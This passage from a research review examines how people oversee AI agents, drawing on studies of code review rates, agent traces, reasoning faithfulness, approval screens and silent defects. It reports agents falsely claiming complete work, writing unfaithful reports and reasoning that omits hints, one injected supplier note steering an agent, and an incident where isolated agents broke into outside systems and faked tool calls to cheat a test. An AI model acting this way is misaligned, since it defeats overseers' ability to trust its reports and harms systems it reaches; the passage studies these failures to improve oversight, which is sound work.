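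*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found a more encouraging trend in the full histories of 2,860 projects that had both agent and human pull requests. In mid-2025, people merged more than half of the agent pull requests without human review. By February 2026 the share was about 12%, slightly below the 14% for pull requests written by people. The median time to merge an agent's pull request rose from about 20 minutes to between two and three hours, while the median for human pull requests rose from about five hours to eight.

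The two studies are compatible, since a project can review more of its agents' work and still give each piece less attention. The longer merge times are also consistent with reviewers being busier, although for agents' work, part of the increase is presumably because people now review work they used to merge unread.

Agarwal and colleagues also recorded who did the reviewing. Their figures here average over projects and include the early months, so the share without review is higher:

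| Humans who reviewed the merged pull request | Written by agents | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who started the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Whether agents' pull requests get more independent human review than people's depends on how one counts the person who started the agent. If that person counts as an independent reviewer, 65.5% of agent pull requests had an independent human review, compared with 48% of human ones. If that person counts as the author, with the agent only a tool, the figure for agents drops to 25.4%. The second count is more worrying for supervisors' workload, because the person who started the agent may be running several others at the same time.

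Other studies give very different shares because they count different things. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), which covers popular projects, 11% of 11,048 closed agent pull requests had no human comments. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 71% of agent pull requests had a recorded review, but only AI agents had reviewed 58% of those, which leaves about 30% of all agent pull requests with a recorded human review. A person may read a change without commenting, so these figures probably understate how often somebody looked.

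When people do review agents' code, they may take longer to reach a decision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The paper's own survey of 239 practitioners suggests where the extra work comes from. Most respondents didn't reject AI-written pull requests as such, but they wanted a limited scope, a reason for the change, evidence of testing, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code. When these are missing, the reviewer has to supply them, so even a correct change can take a lot of work to review.

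Some projects are trying to shift this burden back to whoever submits the code. Rahman and colleagues cite a count in which 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects had AI policies, and 74% of those policies required human involvement.

### Do more reliable agents need less supervision?

An agent that seldom makes mistakes should need less attention per task, so one person should be able to supervise more such agents. The robot studies partly support this, since fan-out was higher for the robot that could plan. Reviewers of reliable agents also spend less time writing corrections and checking second attempts.

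But the reviewer still has to check whether the work is right, and checking doesn't take less time just because the work usually is right. Longer runs don't necessarily help either. If an agent goes from 10-minute runs with a 2-minute check to 60-minute runs with a 12-minute check, fan-out is still six. Fan-out rises only if neglect time grows by a larger factor than checking time.

People can also choose to check less, and whether that is safe depends on what happens to the total harm. Let *N* be the number of actions and *s* the average cost of a harmful action that goes ahead. With *p* again the share of actions that are harmful and *r* the share of those that the reviewer stops, the expected harm is

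$$N \times p \times (1 - r) \times s$$

Suppose a company's agents take 1,000 actions a month, 2% of them harmful, and the reviewer stops half of the harmful ones, so ten get through. A better agent then cuts the error rate to 0.5%, and the company triples its use to 3,000 actions. Now 15 are harmful and 7.5 get through. But if the company has also moved the agents from test systems to production, where a mistake does twice as much harm, the total harm is equivalent to 15 of the old mistakes, a 50% increase. It rises because the error rate fell by a factor of four while volume and stakes together rose by a factor of six. If the heavier load also cuts the reviewer's catch rate from 50% to 25%, the harm is equivalent to 22.5 old mistakes, more than double the original.

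The argument for lighter supervision therefore holds when errors fall faster than the combined rise in volume and stakes. It is most convincing where a company fixes the number and type of tasks in advance. Elsewhere, better agents are a reason to use more of them. One practitioner interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) said that "now you can do more, so you feel like you need to do more". Harvard Business Review's *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (2026) reports that some firms reward employees for the amount of AI processing they use, which encourages volume whether or not anyone has time to check the results.

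Reviewers can also divide their time by risk instead of cutting every review equally. Agarwal and colleagues found signs of this in projects that merge some work unreviewed. These projects skipped review for 69% of agents' changes to tests, 41% of their reorganizations of existing code and 25% of their bug fixes, while the rates for human-written changes varied only between 8% and 14%. If reviewers judge risk correctly, one person can cover more agents and still do the most important checks. Skipping review of test changes is questionable, because an agent that weakens a test also weakens the check on everything it writes afterward.

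## Can a supervisor tell from the record what an agent did?

Someone who supervises several agents, or returns to one after an hour away, has to work out what happened from the trace. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) distinguishes the plan an agent states, the log of its tool calls, and its final report to the user. The log deserves more trust than the other two because the harness records it as the calls happen, while the agent writes the plan and the report itself. In the disk task, the log would contain `docker system prune -a --volumes --force` exactly as it ran. The agent could truthfully report that it had removed unused Docker data without mentioning `--volumes`, the one option that mattered.

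It is rarely practical for a supervisor to read the whole record. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to find which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the raw record was 7,230 words long, which would take about half an hour to read.

Agents' final reports leave out most of what the agents did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared reports with logs in 5,851 sessions from the *SWE-chat* collection, which contained 355,942 tool calls. Agents mentioned about one action in eleven. A language model given only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log, even though it had to name only the kinds of action. A good summary should omit most of the log, since a supervisor doesn't need a list of every file the agent opened. But agents reported just as little in sessions that later needed human correction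 as in the others, so a supervisor can't treat a thin report as a sign that something went wrong.

### Three studies of people checking an agent's work

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) looked for a level of detail between these extremes. They ran three studies with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. Its trace shows the planned steps, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

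In the first study, people ran three tasks at once and could edit the plan or take over the browser. Leaving aside attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, person and agent together failed:

- 1 of 9 attempts to put a pizza in an online shopping cart
- 5 of 10 attempts to collect a website's tuna appetizer recipes
- 10 of 12 attempts to work out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium

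The aquarium errors were small and easy to overlook. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six people noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the agent's account that it had added three items to the cart, when the cart held two.

The second study tested three shorter summaries. A *flowchart* showed the agent's main actions in sequence. A *citation* summary explained the answer in a paragraph, with links to screenshots. A *specification* listed what had to be true for the answer to be correct, and the assumptions the agent had made, such as that the family would bring no guests to the museum. Participants judged finished answers, some of them wrong:

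| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

The specification did best but took longest. Each design was tested on different tasks, so the flowchart may have had harder ones. Participants' comments are more informative than the ranking. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake easy because it shows that the agent visited the right kind of website but doesn't show that it misread the price there. Yet people who saw the specification complained that they had lost the context, and they went back to the full trace more often than people with the other summaries.

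In the third study, the researchers attached a specification to the full trace, so that clicking a requirement showed the matching text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
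| Time, when the person found the error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence (1–7), when the person missed the error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

*Hedges' g* expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations, so that researchers can compare effects measured in seconds with effects measured in rating points:

$$g = J \times \frac{\bar{x}_\text{new} - \bar{x}_\text{old}}{s}$$

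Here *s* is the standard deviation of the individual results, and *J* is a small-sample correction slightly below 1. People who found an error took 41 seconds less with the new interface. Dividing that difference by the standard deviation of individual times, about 62 seconds, gives −0.67, or −0.65 after the correction. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

A large *g* from a small sample is still uncertain. The interval for time includes zero, so the interface may not have helped people find errors faster. When wrong answers are included, the saving was only 12 seconds. The interval for people's confidence barely excludes zero, and the calculation treats the answers as independent although some came from the same person.

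The accuracy result is less encouraging than "no meaningful change" suggests. The published averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers whether they used the ordinary trace or the new interface. Correct judgments rose from 35 to 37 with the new interface only because participants rejected two fewer right answers. So the share of errors they caught, *r* in the earlier formulas, didn't change, but those who missed an error were more confident with the new interface.

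One likely reason is the green check mark that participants saw beside each requirement the agent claimed to have met. The researchers placed these marks by hand, following the agent's own account, so even a false claim got a check mark. This was a reasonable imitation of a product that builds its summary from what the agent writes, but it repeats the agent's errors in the display that is supposed to expose them.

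### A plausible result from the wrong procedure

In the aquarium task, a person could look up the right price, but in some tasks the result gives no hint that anything is wrong. Passi and Singh did their fieldwork at a biology laboratory that tests agents on routine research work. One task was to compare the speed of fruit flies with a light on and off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent instead used a single fly, for which it had plenty of data, to represent the whole group.

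That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the agent's answer fell within the permitted tolerance and it passed. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its number. The shortcut's accuracy depends on which fly the agent picks. If five flies move at speeds of 4, 9, 10, 11 and 16, the average is 10. Picking the third fly gives exactly that, but picking the fifth gives 16.

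The error in the laboratory's other case would be harder to catch, even with the full trace. An agent had to label each video frame by whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher had a quick check, a plot of the left and right legs, which should alternate as the fly walks. But the programming language Python counts from zero, while MATLAB counts from one. If an agent passes data between them without adjusting, every label ends up one frame off, yet the code runs without errors and the legs still alternate on the plot.

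The fly shortcut left evidence in the log because the agent wrote code that read one fly's data. The frame error was a missing conversion, and a log has no entry for a step the agent never took. A reviewer can find the error only if they already know the conversion should be there. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies ran into the same limit when they wanted to see which sources the agent hadn't tried and what it had looked for but not found.

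### Does the stated reasoning explain the action?

Many agents write out reasoning before they act, which could give a supervisor an ideal record. Researchers test whether such reasoning is *faithful*, meaning that it includes what actually influenced the model. They often plant a hint toward a wrong answer in a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that the user favors option B. If the model chooses B, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

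*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites earlier tests in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young also tested models with public weights, comparing the working notes each model wrote before answering with the answer it showed the user. A keyword search found an acknowledgment in about 87.5% of the notes but only 28.6% of the answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases from the same data in which 12 models had given the hinted wrong answer. Notes and answer diverged in 55.4% of these cases, ranging from 19.6% to 94.7% by model. In some cases, the model would presumably have chosen the wrong answer without the hint, so there was no influence to acknowledge.

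On these figures, a supervisor should read the notes rather than the answer. But Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found notes in only 11.5% of coding sessions. The median length of those notes was 40 characters, which suggests that the products had stored short summaries instead of the original text.

Another way to test reasoning is to delete a step and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tried this with 16 models. Fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary in general-purpose models, compared with 74% to 88% in OpenAI's o4-mini on five of six tasks. An unnecessary step can still be true, because a model that can answer an easy question without writing out steps can also explain the answer correctly. Written reasoning may be a better guide on hard tasks, where the model needs it to reach the answer.

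These tests all use questions with short answers, and none measures how often an agent's reasoning misleads a supervisor about a tool call. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a problem that may be more relevant to agents. Without planting any hints, it found cases in which a model's reasoning contained nothing false but still gave a reader no way to predict what the model would do. The Docker case could be similar. "Remove Docker data that no container is using" is an accurate reason for the command, but a programmer could agree with it without expecting the command to delete the database.

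### What agents leave out of their reports

Checking an agent's report against its log is simpler than checking its reasoning, because nobody has to guess what influenced the model. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, to review every file in a collection and explain how they had scoped the review. The researchers planted defects in five collections, each small enough to fit in every model's context window, and counted a file as read if the agent had seen one line unique to it.

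Even by that lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). In four out of five of those runs, the user wouldn't have learned this from the agent:

| What the agent did | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Saw part of every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Left files unread and disclosed it | 152 | 76.8% |
| Left files unread and didn't mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
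| Left files unread and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened everything. Agents that disclosed that their review was incomplete missed the most, partly because many of their runs came from a set of mathematical proofs whose defects were hard to find. But their users knew that the work was unfinished and could ask for the rest.

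When the researchers required agents to split the work among subagents, the agents covered more files. Among the reviews that were still incomplete, between 83% and 100% misled the user, depending on the model. A person who supervises one lead agent instead of five subagents therefore can't assume that the lead agent will report what was skipped.

Smyth and colleagues made the collections hard to review because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behavior, so the rates shouldn't be read as typical. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary work in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They checked 435 reports from real coding sessions against the records of the work that preceded them and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37.2%). This count includes slips that would hardly affect anyone's decision.

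Yang and colleagues also sorted 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated what it achieved, often after doing real work. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had pushed the result to the wrong place, and the pull request the user cared about was unchanged. Another pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check was of the older version, which was still running. A supervisor who asked these agents for evidence would have received real test results and a real health check.

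The user has to notice an agent's inaccurate report of its work before anyone can correct it. After that, dealing with it took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and a median of 5.6 minutes of agent time, not counting the user's time between messages. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions, counts problems only when a developer objected to them. Smyth and colleagues quote its finding that inaccurate self-reports made up 22.6% of those problems. That figure leaves out the inaccurate reports that nobody questioned, which are the ones that defeat oversight.

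Agents may misreport because training rewards them for appearing to finish. A model that grades an agent by its closing message can't distinguish a complete review from one the agent only says is complete, and it may mark down an agent that admits it left something out. Smyth and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they note that OpenAI blamed graders of this kind for false claims by its o3 model. OpenAI then trained models to admit failure on impossible tasks. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

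Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found a pattern that makes agents' reports least useful when a supervisor most needs them. They converted each plan, log and report into a sequence of broad action types, such as reading, writing and executing. Their index is the share of the report's sequence that appears, in order, in the plan, minus the share that appears in the log. Suppose an agent plans to read the code, edit it and run the tests, but skips the tests and still reports all three steps. The plan contains all three reported steps and the log contains two, so the index is 1 − 2/3 = +1/3.

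Overall, agents' reports were no closer to the plan than to the log. But the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log. The comparison is coarse, since editing the wrong file counts the same as editing the right one. Still, this pattern gives supervisors a reason to be wary of a report that matches the approved plan step by step.

Software can do some of this checking. Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the trace. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When given only a one-line request to look for such claims, the same model caught 60%.

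Any such comparison requires a log that the agent can't alter. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the evaluation group METR into an incident involving OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated. The agents broke into systems of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. They expected the scorer to inspect their records, so they tried out ways to tamper with those records. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts showed clear signs of faked tool calls.

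### When the approved call does something else

Even a complete and accurate log can mislead a supervisor, because a tool call's effect can change between when a person approves it and when it runs. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, calls this *stale consent*.

Suppose an agent asks to email a salary spreadsheet to the alias `finance-team`. At 10:00 the alias stands for Ana, Ben and Chloe, and the user approves. At 10:05 a colleague adds Dev, an outside contractor, to the alias for an unrelated project. At 10:10 the agent sends the email, the mail server looks up the alias, and Dev receives the salaries. The executed call matches the approved call character for character, so a supervisor who compares them finds nothing wrong. No one made an obvious mistake, including the user, the colleague and the agent.

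The paper proposes a program called EffectGuard, which sits between the agent and its tools. For a risky action, it first performs a *dry run*, working out what the call would do without doing it. The user then approves the result, in this case an email to Ana, Ben and Chloe, instead of the alias. Immediately before sending, EffectGuard works out the effect again. If *A* is the set of effects the user approved and *C* the set that would now occur, the action may proceed only if

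$$C \subseteq A$$

With Dev on the list, *C* contains a recipient who isn't in *A*, so the email doesn't go out under the old approval. If Chloe had left the team instead, everyone in *C* would still be in *A*, and the email could go out. A simpler safeguard that stopped the action after any change would needlessly block the email in the second case.

The researchers tested 1,377 actions proposed by real models in four simulated settings. When approval covered the tool, the session or the call's arguments, 7.8% of the actions (about 107) had a broader effect than the user had approved. With EffectGuard, no action had a broader effect than approved, and no harmless action was blocked. Replacing the alias with the actual addresses in the approval prompt helps only partly. That kind of substitution was possible in only 49% of cases, and it still failed when, for instance, the call relied on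 a default setting that the service filled in later.

The 7.8% depends on how often things changed in the simulations, so it doesn't indicate how common stale consent is in real use. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) provides some evidence from 17 security flaws in three real agent products, whose makers have since fixed them. In five, an approval remained in force after the facts behind it had changed. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the approval had never covered what the agent's software did. Rechecking for changes would address only the five, whereas comparing the actual effect with the approved one could in principle catch all 17.

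Santos-Grueiro proposes that the service carrying out the action should check the approval in the same indivisible step, because something could still change between a recheck and the action. Relying on the agent to notice a change is a poor alternative. Five models that knew the authorization rule mostly took unauthorized actions when nothing alerted them to a change, even when they could have discovered it by looking.

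The person who approves a list of effects also has to understand it. Docker gives anonymous volumes long random names, so a dry run of the prune command might show the programmer that it will delete a volume called `3f9a…`. To be useful, the dry run would also have to show what the volume contains, or at least which container created it.

### When the earlier steps matter

Some actions look harmless even with an accurate list of their effects, because the problem lies in what the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file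 name is ordinary, so the user can recognize the problem only by connecting the request with the earlier copying.

The researchers gave 80 volunteers one of four approval screens and asked each to judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact tool call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
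| Also the user's original instruction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked to their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

More information helped people tell safe requests from unsafe ones. Their sensitivity, as defined in signal detection theory, rose from about 1.3 with the short description to 1.8 with the linked version, so they weren't just refusing more of everything. But they needed at least twice as long per request, and, as in Yan's experiment, unsafe requests were far more common than in real use.

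Organizing the facts may help more than supplying them alone, but this is less certain. After adjustment, the linked version reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the plain log, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, participants approved 7 of 30 requests with each version.

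## Does checking the finished work catch the errors?

Someone who hasn't watched an agent work or read its trace can still examine what it produced. With code, this usually means running it and seeing whether the tests pass. That won't find *silent defects*, which are errors in finished work that the available checks don't reveal. In an October 2026 experiment, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues), programmers fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%), although they had done some checking beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 tasks.

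### Six tasks with a coding agent

The 36 participants were 19 to 35 years old, and most rated their Python skills as intermediate. Each completed six short programming tasks with an agent that edited the file directly. They could read and change the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. Before they could hand in a task, the code had to pass automated checks whose contents they couldn't see. They were warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality.

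The researchers controlled the code the agent produced in each of the six tasks. In two tasks, the code was correct. In two others, it had an obvious fault that made the checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect but passed the checks. Participants did one task of each kind, saw how their solutions had done, and then did another of each kind. One silent-defect task has no recorded outcome, which leaves 71.

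In the billing task, the code had to work out what each member owed by adding approved charges, subtracting refunds and ignoring cancelled charges. The agent's code treated refunds like cancellations and ignored them too. With some made-up amounts:

| Test | Correct total | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|
| A $40 charge | $40 | $40 |
| A $40 charge and a cancelled $15 charge | $40 | $40 |
| A $40 charge and a $40 refund | $0 | $40 |

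The agent's total differs from the correct total by exactly the amount refunded, so any test without a refund will pass. That includes the example supplied with the task and the test with a cancelled charge, even though the second checks a real requirement. A test with any refund would expose the error, and a refund equal to the charge makes it easy to see because the total should be zero.

Nine of the 12 people who received this defect fixed it, the best result for any task. The worst result was one in 12, for code that merged overlapping classes in the same room. The code used "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than", so it also merged a class ending at 10:00 with one starting at 10:00.

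### Where the checking broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues used the participants' messages, test runs and edits to work out how far each person got:

| How far the person got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect, but didn't recognize it | 5 |
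| Recognized the defect, but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 35 tasks, participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect. They recognized the defect in 30 of those tasks and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects without a targeted test, at least one of them by reading the code.

Most failures came from checking the wrong thing. In 34 of the 43 cases where people missed a defect, they never produced evidence of it. When people did have such evidence, they fixed the defect about three-quarters of the time. A company that only requires reviewers to run more tests would therefore not address the main difficulty, which is deciding what to test.

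The general checks included rerunning the supplied example and asking the agent to "check" the solution without saying what to look for. One participant had the agent write tests and then ran them. Another noticed that the example for merging duplicate tags never mixed uppercase and lowercase letters, tried that case, and saw it fail.

Tests written by the agent may repeat its mistakes. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) points out that when AI produces both the code and the tests, the tests are not independent evidence. An agent that wrongly assumes refunds should be ignored could write a test that expects $40 in the last row of the billing table, and its code would pass.

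Having another agent review the code helps only if that agent notices the problem. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of a financial technology startup, describes an engineer who has agents review pull requests and then decides which of their findings are valid. This can remove false complaints, but an engineer who checks only what the agents found may miss the same problems they did.

### Confidence compared with detection

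In 34 of the 43 missed cases (79%), participants rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, their average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't. In the second round, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94. If a team had given a second review only to work that its reviewer rated 3 or lower, it would have rechecked nine of the 43 missed cases.

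Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. People who generally rated themselves highly didn't check more than people who rated themselves low. A manager might therefore learn more by asking "Did you check this more carefully than usual?" than by asking "Are you sure?"

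Time spent on a task was a stronger signal of whether participants fixed the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into the repair itself, so this doesn't show that five more minutes of checking would have exposed the defects they missed.

They also spent a larger share of the time not typing when they succeeded (62%, compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Software that measured oversight by counting keystrokes could misclassify careful reviewers as idle. Neither eye movements nor heart activity reliably indicated whether someone would catch a defect.

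Scientists who program show a similar mismatch between confidence and checking. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analyzed 527 researchers' accounts of a recent task they had done with AI. Just over half described running the code, 3% mentioned automated tests, and 2% mentioned review by another person. Researchers' confidence in their evaluation was related to their confidence in the tool and in themselves, but not reliably to the checks they described. Some may have done checks they didn't write down, so these percentages are probably underestimates.

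### What made people more alert

Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). They did extra checking about 91% of the time in both rounds, but made better use of it in the second. In the first round, they produced revealing evidence in 15 tasks and recognized the defect in 11 of them. In the second, they produced such evidence in 20 tasks and recognized the defect in 19.

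This improvement is encouraging, since it took only three tasks and a look at the results. But every participant saw the results between rounds, so the experiment can't separate the effects of feedback and practice. Some of the improvement may also have come from suspicion. One participant who had failed a task began to think "there might be a trap in the questions".

That suspicion was justified, because four of the six tasks contained a defect. Defects are probably rarer in ordinary work, and the prevalence effect suggests people would catch a smaller share of them there.

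A visible failure might also make people more careful. In interviews before the experiment, one regular AI user said a made-up citation had "snapped me out of it". In the experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the task came immediately after a visible failure. When one task with correct output came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The researchers suggest that people's alertness faded after a single success.

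The second group had only six people. The difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.046) and remained so after adjusting for task difficulty, but Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. The size of the drop is another reason for caution. Participants fixed about 39% of silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round, so if alertness had merely faded, the rate should have fallen back to about 39%, not to 9%. Either the correct task made people less careful than they were at the start, or chance made the drop look larger than it was.

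### How experienced developers check agents' work

Participants in a laboratory have no stake in the code and won't have to maintain it. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used agents at work, 12 of them at the researchers' own employer, Microsoft. The interviews took place in July and August 2025. The developers described four forms of oversight work:

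- *A priori control*: setting limits and standing instructions before giving the agent a task. One developer keeps a list of things that the agent must never delete.
- *Co-planning*: drafting a plan with the agent and dividing the job into small pieces, partly so that the results will be easier to review.
- *Real-time monitoring*: watching the agent and stepping in when it goes wrong. The developers rarely did this, perhaps because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly.
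- *Post hoc review*: inspecting and correcting the finished work. This was the form they talked about most.

Developers found agent-written code hard to review because they hadn't written it. One wanted to make a very small change, such as to a font size, and first had to spend "quite a bit of time" understanding the code. Another compared reviewing it to reading someone else's handwriting. Agents also produce a lot of code, and each correction can cause changes elsewhere, so the developer has to review everything again.

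*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 385 participants accepted incorrect changes more often when the code was more complex. Whether a change was labeled as written by a human or an AI had no statistically supported effect.

To keep up, the developers in the interviews used four shortcuts. They trusted the agent's plan and took passing tests as proof, the two shortcuts that Mitchell and colleagues describe. They also skimmed the code and the agent's explanations for anything that looked wrong, and they trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject. One developer, who had read every line of a feature before releasing it but had not known Go, the programming language it was written in, a month earlier, said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works."

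Someone could use all four shortcuts and still miss the billing defect. The plan might correctly mention refunds, the tests might pass, the code might look tidy, and a developer who doesn't know the company's billing rules would have no reason to object.

Dhanorkar and colleagues argue that developers take these shortcuts because agents produce too much for anyone to examine fully, not because they are lazy, and that people have to settle for oversight that is good enough. Some developers checked exhaustively when the work called for it. One, who works on code that other teams depend on, said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." The researchers relied on developers' own accounts, so the study can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through.

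Most people don't seem to read all of the AI-generated code they run. In the survey *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), 25% of respondents said they thoroughly read every line before running it. Almost all of them (99.1%) had at least once accepted AI code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug.

### Can people check the tests instead of the code?

One developer in the interviews proposed that people take full responsibility for the tests and stop reading the code. If the tests captured exactly what the designer wanted, any code that passed them would be acceptable. People would have much less to read, but they would have to recognize a wrong test.

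In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested how well programmers judge assertions, a closely related skill. An *assertion* is a line of code that states what must be true and raises an error if it isn't. The researchers showed 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professional developers, short functions with AI-written assertions about the results. The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

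The programmers still did better than chance. They rejected 49% of the incorrect assertions and 26% of the correct ones, while coin flips would have rejected about half of each. In signal detection theory, those rates give a sensitivity of about 0.6, which means the programmers could only weakly distinguish correct assertions from incorrect ones.

One function returned the items that two lists share, without repeats. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right result is [1], but the incorrect assertion required [1, 1]. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion recognized that it was wrong. The assertion works for many inputs. As with the missing refund, the error appears only in a particular kind of case, here when the first list has a repeated item.

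Plain-English explanations didn't improve accuracy overall. When comments left out part of what the assertion required, programmers judged less accurately than with exact comments, yet felt more confident than with no comment. An agent's brief, accurate-sounding summary of its tests could have the same effect.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated the assertions. Newer models probably write fewer wrong ones, but that would not make people any better at spotting the errors that remain.

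### What human review does catch

In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, more skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. These rates are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which suggests that the useful knowledge was about programming. But Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that experience predicted accuracy. Perhaps knowing how to program helps people think of good tests more than it helps them judge a single line of logic.

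People who know a project well can catch errors that its tests miss. METR asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests without telling them who had written the code. According to METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the pull requests that had passed the automated tests. They rejected some for poor style, but others because the code didn't solve the problem or broke something else.

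The "roughly half" figure already accounts for maintainers being strict or inconsistent. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes in a comparison set, even though the projects had merged all of them. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones may do better. The study doesn't establish how many defects the maintainers overlooked.

Developers also correct agents during everyday work. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* identified 16,118 problems, of which 90.5% did no more than take up developers' effort or reduce their trust, and 11 caused damage that was hard to reverse. Of the problems that the records show were resolved, 91.5% were fixed after a developer objected, and 3% were corrected by the agent unprompted. The paper concludes that developers often deal with mistakes themselves before these can spread, but argues that this may not continue as agents work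 unattended for longer. These figures exclude defects that nobody noticed.

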